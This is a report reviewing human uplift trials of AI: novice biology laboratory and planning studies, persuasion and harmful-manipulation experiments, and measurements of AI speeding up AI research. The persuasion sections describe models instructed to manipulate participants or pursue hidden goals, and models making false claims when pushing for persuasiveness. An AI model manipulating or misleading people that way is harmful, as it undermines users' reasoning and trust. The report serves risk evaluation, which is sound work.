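Knowledge tests can't show whether the novice would succeed, and most of them are now close to saturated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 but have since reached nearly perfect scores on most of them. A model might help a novice more than a textbook does. A capable model might give real-time help to someone who gets stuck in an unfamiliar procedure, which Anthropic notes a website can't do.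 It might also pass on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing a job rather than reading about it.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far (Hong and colleagues) from 26 June to 22 August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were quite similar to the people with basic technical backgrounds mentioned in Anthropic's threshold.

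After a four-hour course on using AI, 77 participants got access to AI models and the internet, and 76 got access to the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

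The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. At first the strongest were Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with the best models available that summer, rather than with a *model snapshot*, a version of a model that researchers keep unchanged throughout a study.

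| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues chose the last row as their main result before the trial began. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

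The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. However, this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. Across the tasks, the AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

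### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a little luck could have reversed the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, is therefore wide. It runs from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

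Hong and colleagues designed the trial for much higher success rates, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing. Even the more cautious forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The result is strong evidence against a gain of 20 percentage points, since multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.6 gives only about 17%, a gain of about 11 points. But it doesn't rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances, which is about the relative effect Hong and colleagues had assumed.

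Hong and colleagues also calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect, given how few people succeeded without AI. If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement, compared with 73% if the rate rose to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore fair evidence against a large improvement but very weak evidence against a small one.

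Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves more caution than the planned comparison. But it uses much more information, because modest effects are easier to detect on tasks that about half of people complete than on a sequence that almost nobody finishes. The best reading of the trial as a whole is that AI had a modest benefit.

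Conditions were in some ways easier than in a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials without attracting attention. They also did each task separately, so they didn't have to use their own results from one task in the next. In other ways the conditions were harder. Participants couldn't ask other people for help or study outside the sessions, and they had to stop after 156 hours, whereas a real attacker could keep going for a year. Extra time could let the internet group catch up if AI mainly makes people faster, but it could also let the AI group finish more of the tasks it had partly completed.

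### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The AI helped little, even though the same models beat experts on written tests. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. The AI group's belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks.

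SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a policy research organisation, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task, which begins with a choice of materials that requires no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

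If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan were likely more capable than the rest. Still, because of bad advice, the trial may have missed a substantial part of what AI could do for a novice.

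Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it comes from examining the models' advice. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a newer laboratory trial, so the best laboratory evidence is still about models from the summer of 2025.

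Researchers also disagree about how long a lack of manual skill would hold someone back. Writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people have lumped together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

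The Active Site trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, though the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five completed any of the three later tasks, with or without AI.

Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and fix some failures. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells, and the researchers didn't measure how much the system would help a novice. If such laboratories become common, a trial of novices working by hand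 could underestimate the risk, even with the newest model.

### A small pilot and a computer-based study

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

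On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it (the internet group). Chance could explain this gap. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had finished. For the internet group, the paper reports one additional success but a total of three, which doesn't match the group's one success on the first attempt. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck, which would tend to make the groups' results more alike.

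The pilot is more useful for what it showed about running such trials. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that researchers should record in detail how people succeed or fail and worry less about statistical significance. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for AI to raise the success rate. Such tasks can reveal a large effect, but if the effect is small, almost nobody in either group finishes, as happened with Active Site's core tasks.

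*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, found much clearer uplift. Researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, mostly one each, with random assignment to AI or no AI. Another ten people without technical backgrounds worked through the written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

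With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where the researchers had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts.

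This study and the Active Site trial used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain why one found so much more uplift. The obvious difference is the tasks. But the contrast is smaller than it looks from the headline ratios. In the Active Site trial, the success rate for growing cells rose from 55% to 69%, a gain of about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of about 12 points in the computer-based study. The computer-based gain looks far larger as a ratio because so few people answered correctly without AI.

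On most benchmarks, the best model alone did better than novices using AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, for instance, the best model scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. An automated test would therefore have overstated how well novices did with AI. The gap may close as people learn to use the models better.

### Planning trials by AI developers

Developers have mostly tested whether AI helps people write a plan. They report these trials mainly in *system cards*, the reports they publish about a new model and its testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the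 plans against a detailed list of criteria. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift from access to Claude was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to the model.

The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed, although OpenAI had run one earlier with GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's trial of 100 people, GPT-4 improved accuracy at most slightly over the internet alone, and the improvement was not statistically significant. It also describes a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to how workable people's attack plans were. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

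More recent planning trials have tested experts. Biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 to plan the reconstruction of a virus reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as a group with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly involved 33 such biologists, those with AI earned 64% of the marks and those without it earned 37%. Graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

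A planning trial can be finished by the time a model is released. Anthropic published the result for Opus 4 in the system card the day it released the model, whereas the results of the laboratory trials came out after several newer models had replaced the ones tested.

| Trial | Time participants had | Strongest models tested | Published | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's planning trial | Up to 2 days | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | None from Anthropic |
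| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory | About 3 days per attempt | o1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 8 weeks | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 added late | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based | Up to 13 hours per task | Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

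The computer-based study was published as late as the eight-week laboratory trial, even though none of its tasks took longer than 13 hours.

Planning trials are fast because they leave out the physical lab work, which takes longest. A plan can score points for steps its author could never carry out, and a skilled person might fix a flawed plan while working in the lab. Planning trials and lab trials should therefore not substitute for each other, and Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

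Some recent tests also leave out human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three evaluations of OpenAI's newest models, none of which measures uplift. They test whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent methods in computational biology and carry out laboratory work in a simulation.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

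Some critics think that even a perfect trial of novices would test the wrong people. A novice needs a lot of help to become dangerous, while a trained biologist may lack only one or two skills. Experts can also ask more precise questions and notice when the model is wrong. On this view, AI will make experts dangerous first, so a trial of novices will reveal the risk too late.

OpenAI's GPT-4 trial offers a little support for the idea that experts gain more from AI than novices. The 50 experts gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy and the 50 students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Experts don't necessarily gain more at every task. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares suggest that specialists working in their own field mostly gain speed and breadth, and that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They expect states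 to gain relatively less because states already have skilled people, though even a small improvement could matter more in a state's hands.

Testing novices is also useful because they far outnumber trained virologists, so a small increase in each one's chance of success could add up. Some capability thresholds also concern people with basic training, and a trial of experts wouldn't show whether a model had crossed one. But Anthropic already treats several of its newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so this is no longer the main uncertainty about them. It is harder to judge whether a model could replace rare expertise for a well-resourced team developing a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, relying heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts.

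A laboratory trial with experts could test that judgement more directly, but nobody seems to have published one as of May 2026. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, argues in a personal post on METR's website that such trials will be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work could be dangerous enough to need closer oversight. Experts also vary more than novices, so random assignment is less likely to produce evenly matched groups unless the groups are large.

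Even a fairly simple trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65%, by the usual standard of statistical significance. It is hard to recruit 340 undergraduates for a summer, let alone 340 virologists for two months, which may be impossible. Researchers could recruit fewer experts if each did some tasks with AI and some without. But experts could use techniques they learned from the AI in later tasks without it, so the tasks would have to differ enough to prevent this while still being similar enough to compare.

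## Trials of whether AI persuades people

Trials of persuasion are far easier to run than laboratory trials with virologists. Almost any adult can take part, nobody needs equipment, and a conversation with a chatbot takes minutes. This makes them a good test of premise 3, that people can't speed up human trials as much as they can speed up computation.

Most of them follow the same design. Researchers recruit people through a website that pays them to take part in studies. Each participant rates a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 (full disagreement) to 100 (full agreement). A program then randomly assigns them to a conversation with a model that tries to persuade them or to a control condition, often a chat about a neutral topic. Participants rate the statement again straight afterwards, and in some trials weeks or months later. The persuasive effect is the difference between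 the groups' average final ratings:

$$\text{effect}=\bar{y}_{\text{persuasion}}-\bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuasion group ends at 61 and the control group ends at 51. The effect is ten points. The control group is necessary because people may answer a little differently the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

### What makes a model persuasive

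Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, they tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point.

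The researchers also used the conversations to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a participant's mind the most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. So building a more persuasive model also requires data from people, but once that data has been collected, a computer can score new replies.

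Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because models told to make things up made more false claims but weren't significantly more persuasive.

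A developer therefore can't infer how persuasive a model is from its size, or even from a trial of an earlier version with the same name. The developer would have to run a new trial after each major round of post-training, which is only practical if trials are fast.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in 18,978 conversations. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and studied its replies. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can fit into a conversation.

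### Google DeepMind's trial of manipulation

Persuasion can be harmless, so Google DeepMind studied *harmful manipulation*, or influencing people by undermining their ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.

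One group read cards that favoured one side. A second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one side but was told not to deceive. A third group talked to a model that the researchers had told to use manipulative techniques. The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the side being promoted.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
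|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model told to manipulate used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies about public policy, compared with 8.8% for the other model. Yet it changed hardly any more people's minds on that topic. A program can count manipulative replies quickly, but the count would have poorly predicted the effect on people.

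Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants chances to act. In the finance experiments, 62% of people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate them staked bonus money on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On public policy, the AI raised the share willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40% but did not significantly increase donations. On health, it had no significant effect on either action tested. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI added so little.

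Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A fast trial in one country may therefore be a poor guide to results in another, although a developer can run trials in several countries at once.

### Days to collect, months to publish

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) had the fastest data collection. One experiment tested 8,000 people in six days, and a second tested 9,950 people in 13 days.

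| Trial | Participants | Data collection | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, three experiments | 76,977 | 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, first experiment | 8,000 | 18 to 23 September 2025 | April 2026 |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, second experiment | 9,950 | 5 to 17 March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, four experiments | 6,923, plus 295 human persuaders | 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026 | June 2026 |

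Six days is possible because thousands of people can take part at the same time. Holding 8,000 seven-minute conversations one after another would take 39 days. The length of such a trial depends mostly on how quickly researchers can recruit, so money speeds it up, though it could not have shortened the eight weeks of practice in the Active Site trial. Comparing AI with experts adds some delay. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had to recruit debaters and professional fundraisers and have them online at the same time as the participants.

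Much of the remaining delay came from publishing the results rather than from the participants. *Science* published the study of 76,977 people in December 2025, seven months after the last conversation and after OpenAI had released GPT-5. But the researchers had posted their results in July, so most of the wait for the journal didn't delay anyone who needed the evidence. The results of the six-day experiment took longer to appear because the researchers published them with those of the second experiment.

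A developer can report results without waiting for a journal. Google DeepMind first reported results from its manipulation tests in November 2025, the month it released Gemini 3 Pro, and the full paper followed in March 2026. The dates in the table leave out the time needed to design a trial and get ethical approval, so the full evidence lag is longer than the data collection period. But researchers can reuse much of the design and software, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues did for their second experiment. A trial that uses a short conversation and an immediate opinion rating can fit comfortably within a ten-week release interval.

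### Opinions, actions and time

These trials are fast partly because researchers chose an outcome they could measure quickly. They can collect opinion ratings within minutes, but the worry about persuasive AI is usually about what people later do, or what they still believe on election day.

To test whether opinions predict actions, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, where zero means no relationship, and across eight persuasion strategies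 in the second experiment it was 0.18.

These correlations are very uncertain because they come from so few combinations. A measured value of 0.05 from 15 combinations is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. All eight strategies, including some that had no significant effect on opinions, produced many more signatures. A trial that measured only opinions would not have detected the effect of those strategies on signatures.

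Measuring an action can be quick, since signing a petition takes about a minute, but finding out whether an effect lasts takes time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about political issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

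The effect on donations declined similarly. Right after a conversation, people who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable when participants decided what to do with a new bonus.

The follow-up substantially changes how worrying a single conversation looks, and recruiting more participants could not have produced it sooner. By September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model in these experiments, had at least three successors. Even the easiest kind of human trial falls behind new model releases when it has to measure whether an effect lasts.

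### What a short trial leaves out

Many people talk to chatbots every day, and a single chat can't show whether repeated conversations sustain or increase an effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 UK adults were to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the models encouraged a relationship with the user, and 89% of participants completed the trial. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days.

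A trial of companion chatbot use must last at least as long as the use it studies, so learning how a year of companionship affects someone takes at least a year. Shorter trials can study how a relationship begins. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial of the chatbot Replika, people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot. A trial of three or four weeks can therefore cover that stage and still fit in the time between model releases if recruitment and analysis are quick.

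Important real decisions are also hard to study. Researchers can ask people to give away a £1 bonus, but votes are secret and elections happen on fixed dates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may differ for votes or large donations. It may also differ when the human persuader is a friend or a doctor, since everyone in their experiments talked to a stranger.

The need for consent limits what even a longer trial can show. Participants in these experiments agreed to take part and were paid for their attention, whereas a stranger who gets a political message from a chatbot can ignore it. The trials therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical real message. But people might trust a familiar chatbot more than an unknown partner in a survey, so the trials could understate other effects. Secretly manipulating people who had never agreed to be studied might show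 how persuasive AI is outside a trial, but it would be unethical.

### Which decisions use this evidence

Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety policy in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Because the definition includes behaviour, opinion ratings alone can't show whether a model has reached the threshold. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory.

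The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the manipulation threshold and adds lower thresholds for some other risks, but not for manipulation. Under this policy, the company fully assesses each new leading model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version's abilities have increased enough to matter, which it judges partly from the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that such a check could miss a large increase in persuasiveness.

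OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. Persuasion was one of four categories in the first version of its safety policy, but the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, tracks only three. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

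That statement explains where OpenAI would deal with persuasion better than it explains why OpenAI removed it from the framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that under the new policy a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, finds that only the last of these criteria could be a technical reason for leaving persuasion out. Persuasion is measurable. The ten-month follow-up is some evidence that its effects are reversible, since most of the change in opinion disappeared. But an effect that lasts a few weeks could still change the result of an election, and voters can't undo that result when their opinions drift back.

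Three months after OpenAI's change, the European Union published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and a California law, but kept its existing policy as the foundation.

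Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act, for example, bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in a trial, so they measure milder outcomes, such as whether someone gives up part of a small bonus. Regulators then have to judge what those results imply about serious harm.

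## Trials of whether AI speeds up real work

How much AI speeds up people's work is mainly a commercial question, but it becomes a safety question when the work is AI research. The faster researchers can build stronger AI systems, the less time developers and governments have to prepare for what those systems can do. Benchmarks don't measure this speed-up directly. A model that solves every problem on a programming test may still save a researcher little time if explaining the task and checking the answer take nearly as long as doing the work.

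### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as well as models that could replace its researchers. The July 2026 version of the policy defines dramatic acceleration as double the fastest pace of progress over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling.

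According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the possible gap between the two. Models improve because developers use more computing power and researchers find better methods. In Anthropic's example, each of these makes training three times as effective in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would raise the yearly gain to 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years' worth of improvement in methods.

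Cotra, who works at METR, then assumes for simplicity that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour $L$ and on the computing power $K$ available for experiments:

$$\text{rate of improvement in methods}\propto L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$$

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine, and the final estimate is about ten because improvements get harder to find. The equal weights on labour and computing power are a guess, but even if experiments needed no computing power, researchers in Anthropic's example would have to become three times as productive. If a trial found that AI doubled their output, the company would therefore be well below the threshold.

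### Surveys, tests and an index

Early in 2026, surveys of its own staff were one of Anthropic's main sources of evidence. According to METR (2026), the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a poll for Claude Mythos had 130. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but partly because of its own later tests.

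In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. The company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to a news story on the trading platform Webull. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

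METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

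These figures aren't enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while the company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" it.

None of this evidence comes from a human trial. Anthropic can measure the pace of progress without one, provided the benchmarks represent what matters. A trial would be more useful for estimating how much of the acceleration AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but tentative in its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

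### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

METR had already tried to measure AI's effect on work directly. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers of open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse) worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the developers differed in how much they had used AI tools. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, so each developer did some tasks with it and some without.

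Before the random assignment, developers estimated how long each task would take without AI. A blogger who reconstructed the analysis, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, describes it roughly as

$$\log(\text{actual time})=a+b\log(\text{estimated time})+d\,A$$

where $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. Including the estimate removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks simply being bigger. The effect of AI is then a change in time of $e^d-1$.

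Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed matters more today, because AI companies still use staff surveys as evidence.

### The follow-up

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

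| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both follow-up estimates suggest that AI helped, but both intervals are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

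Recruitment was the first problem, because participants had to do about half their tasks without AI and more developers than before refused to take part. One developer from the first trial wanted to help, "but also I really like using AI!" The trial therefore tended to miss the developers who expected AI to help them most.

The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As an invented example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, an average of 27.5%. If the developer withholds those three, the measured saving is 5%.

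Some developers also failed to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that go slowly without AI, the finished ones make working without it look faster than it is. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse or withhold tasks. METR thinks the main reason, though, was higher expectations of AI.

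Time spent on tasks also became hard to measure, because a developer who sets an agent to work may do something unrelated while waiting, and when several agents are running it is unclear which time belongs to which task. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time didn't always produce equally good work.

TFD tried to estimate how much the missing tasks could matter. Across the whole sample, AI saved 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. TFD then assumed that half of the possible data was missing and that the missing half resembled these favourable cases, which raised the saving to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI, but they may still understate the saving, because one participant described avoiding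 tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, a saving of 90%. The submitted tasks cannot show how common such tasks were.

### A control group that disappears

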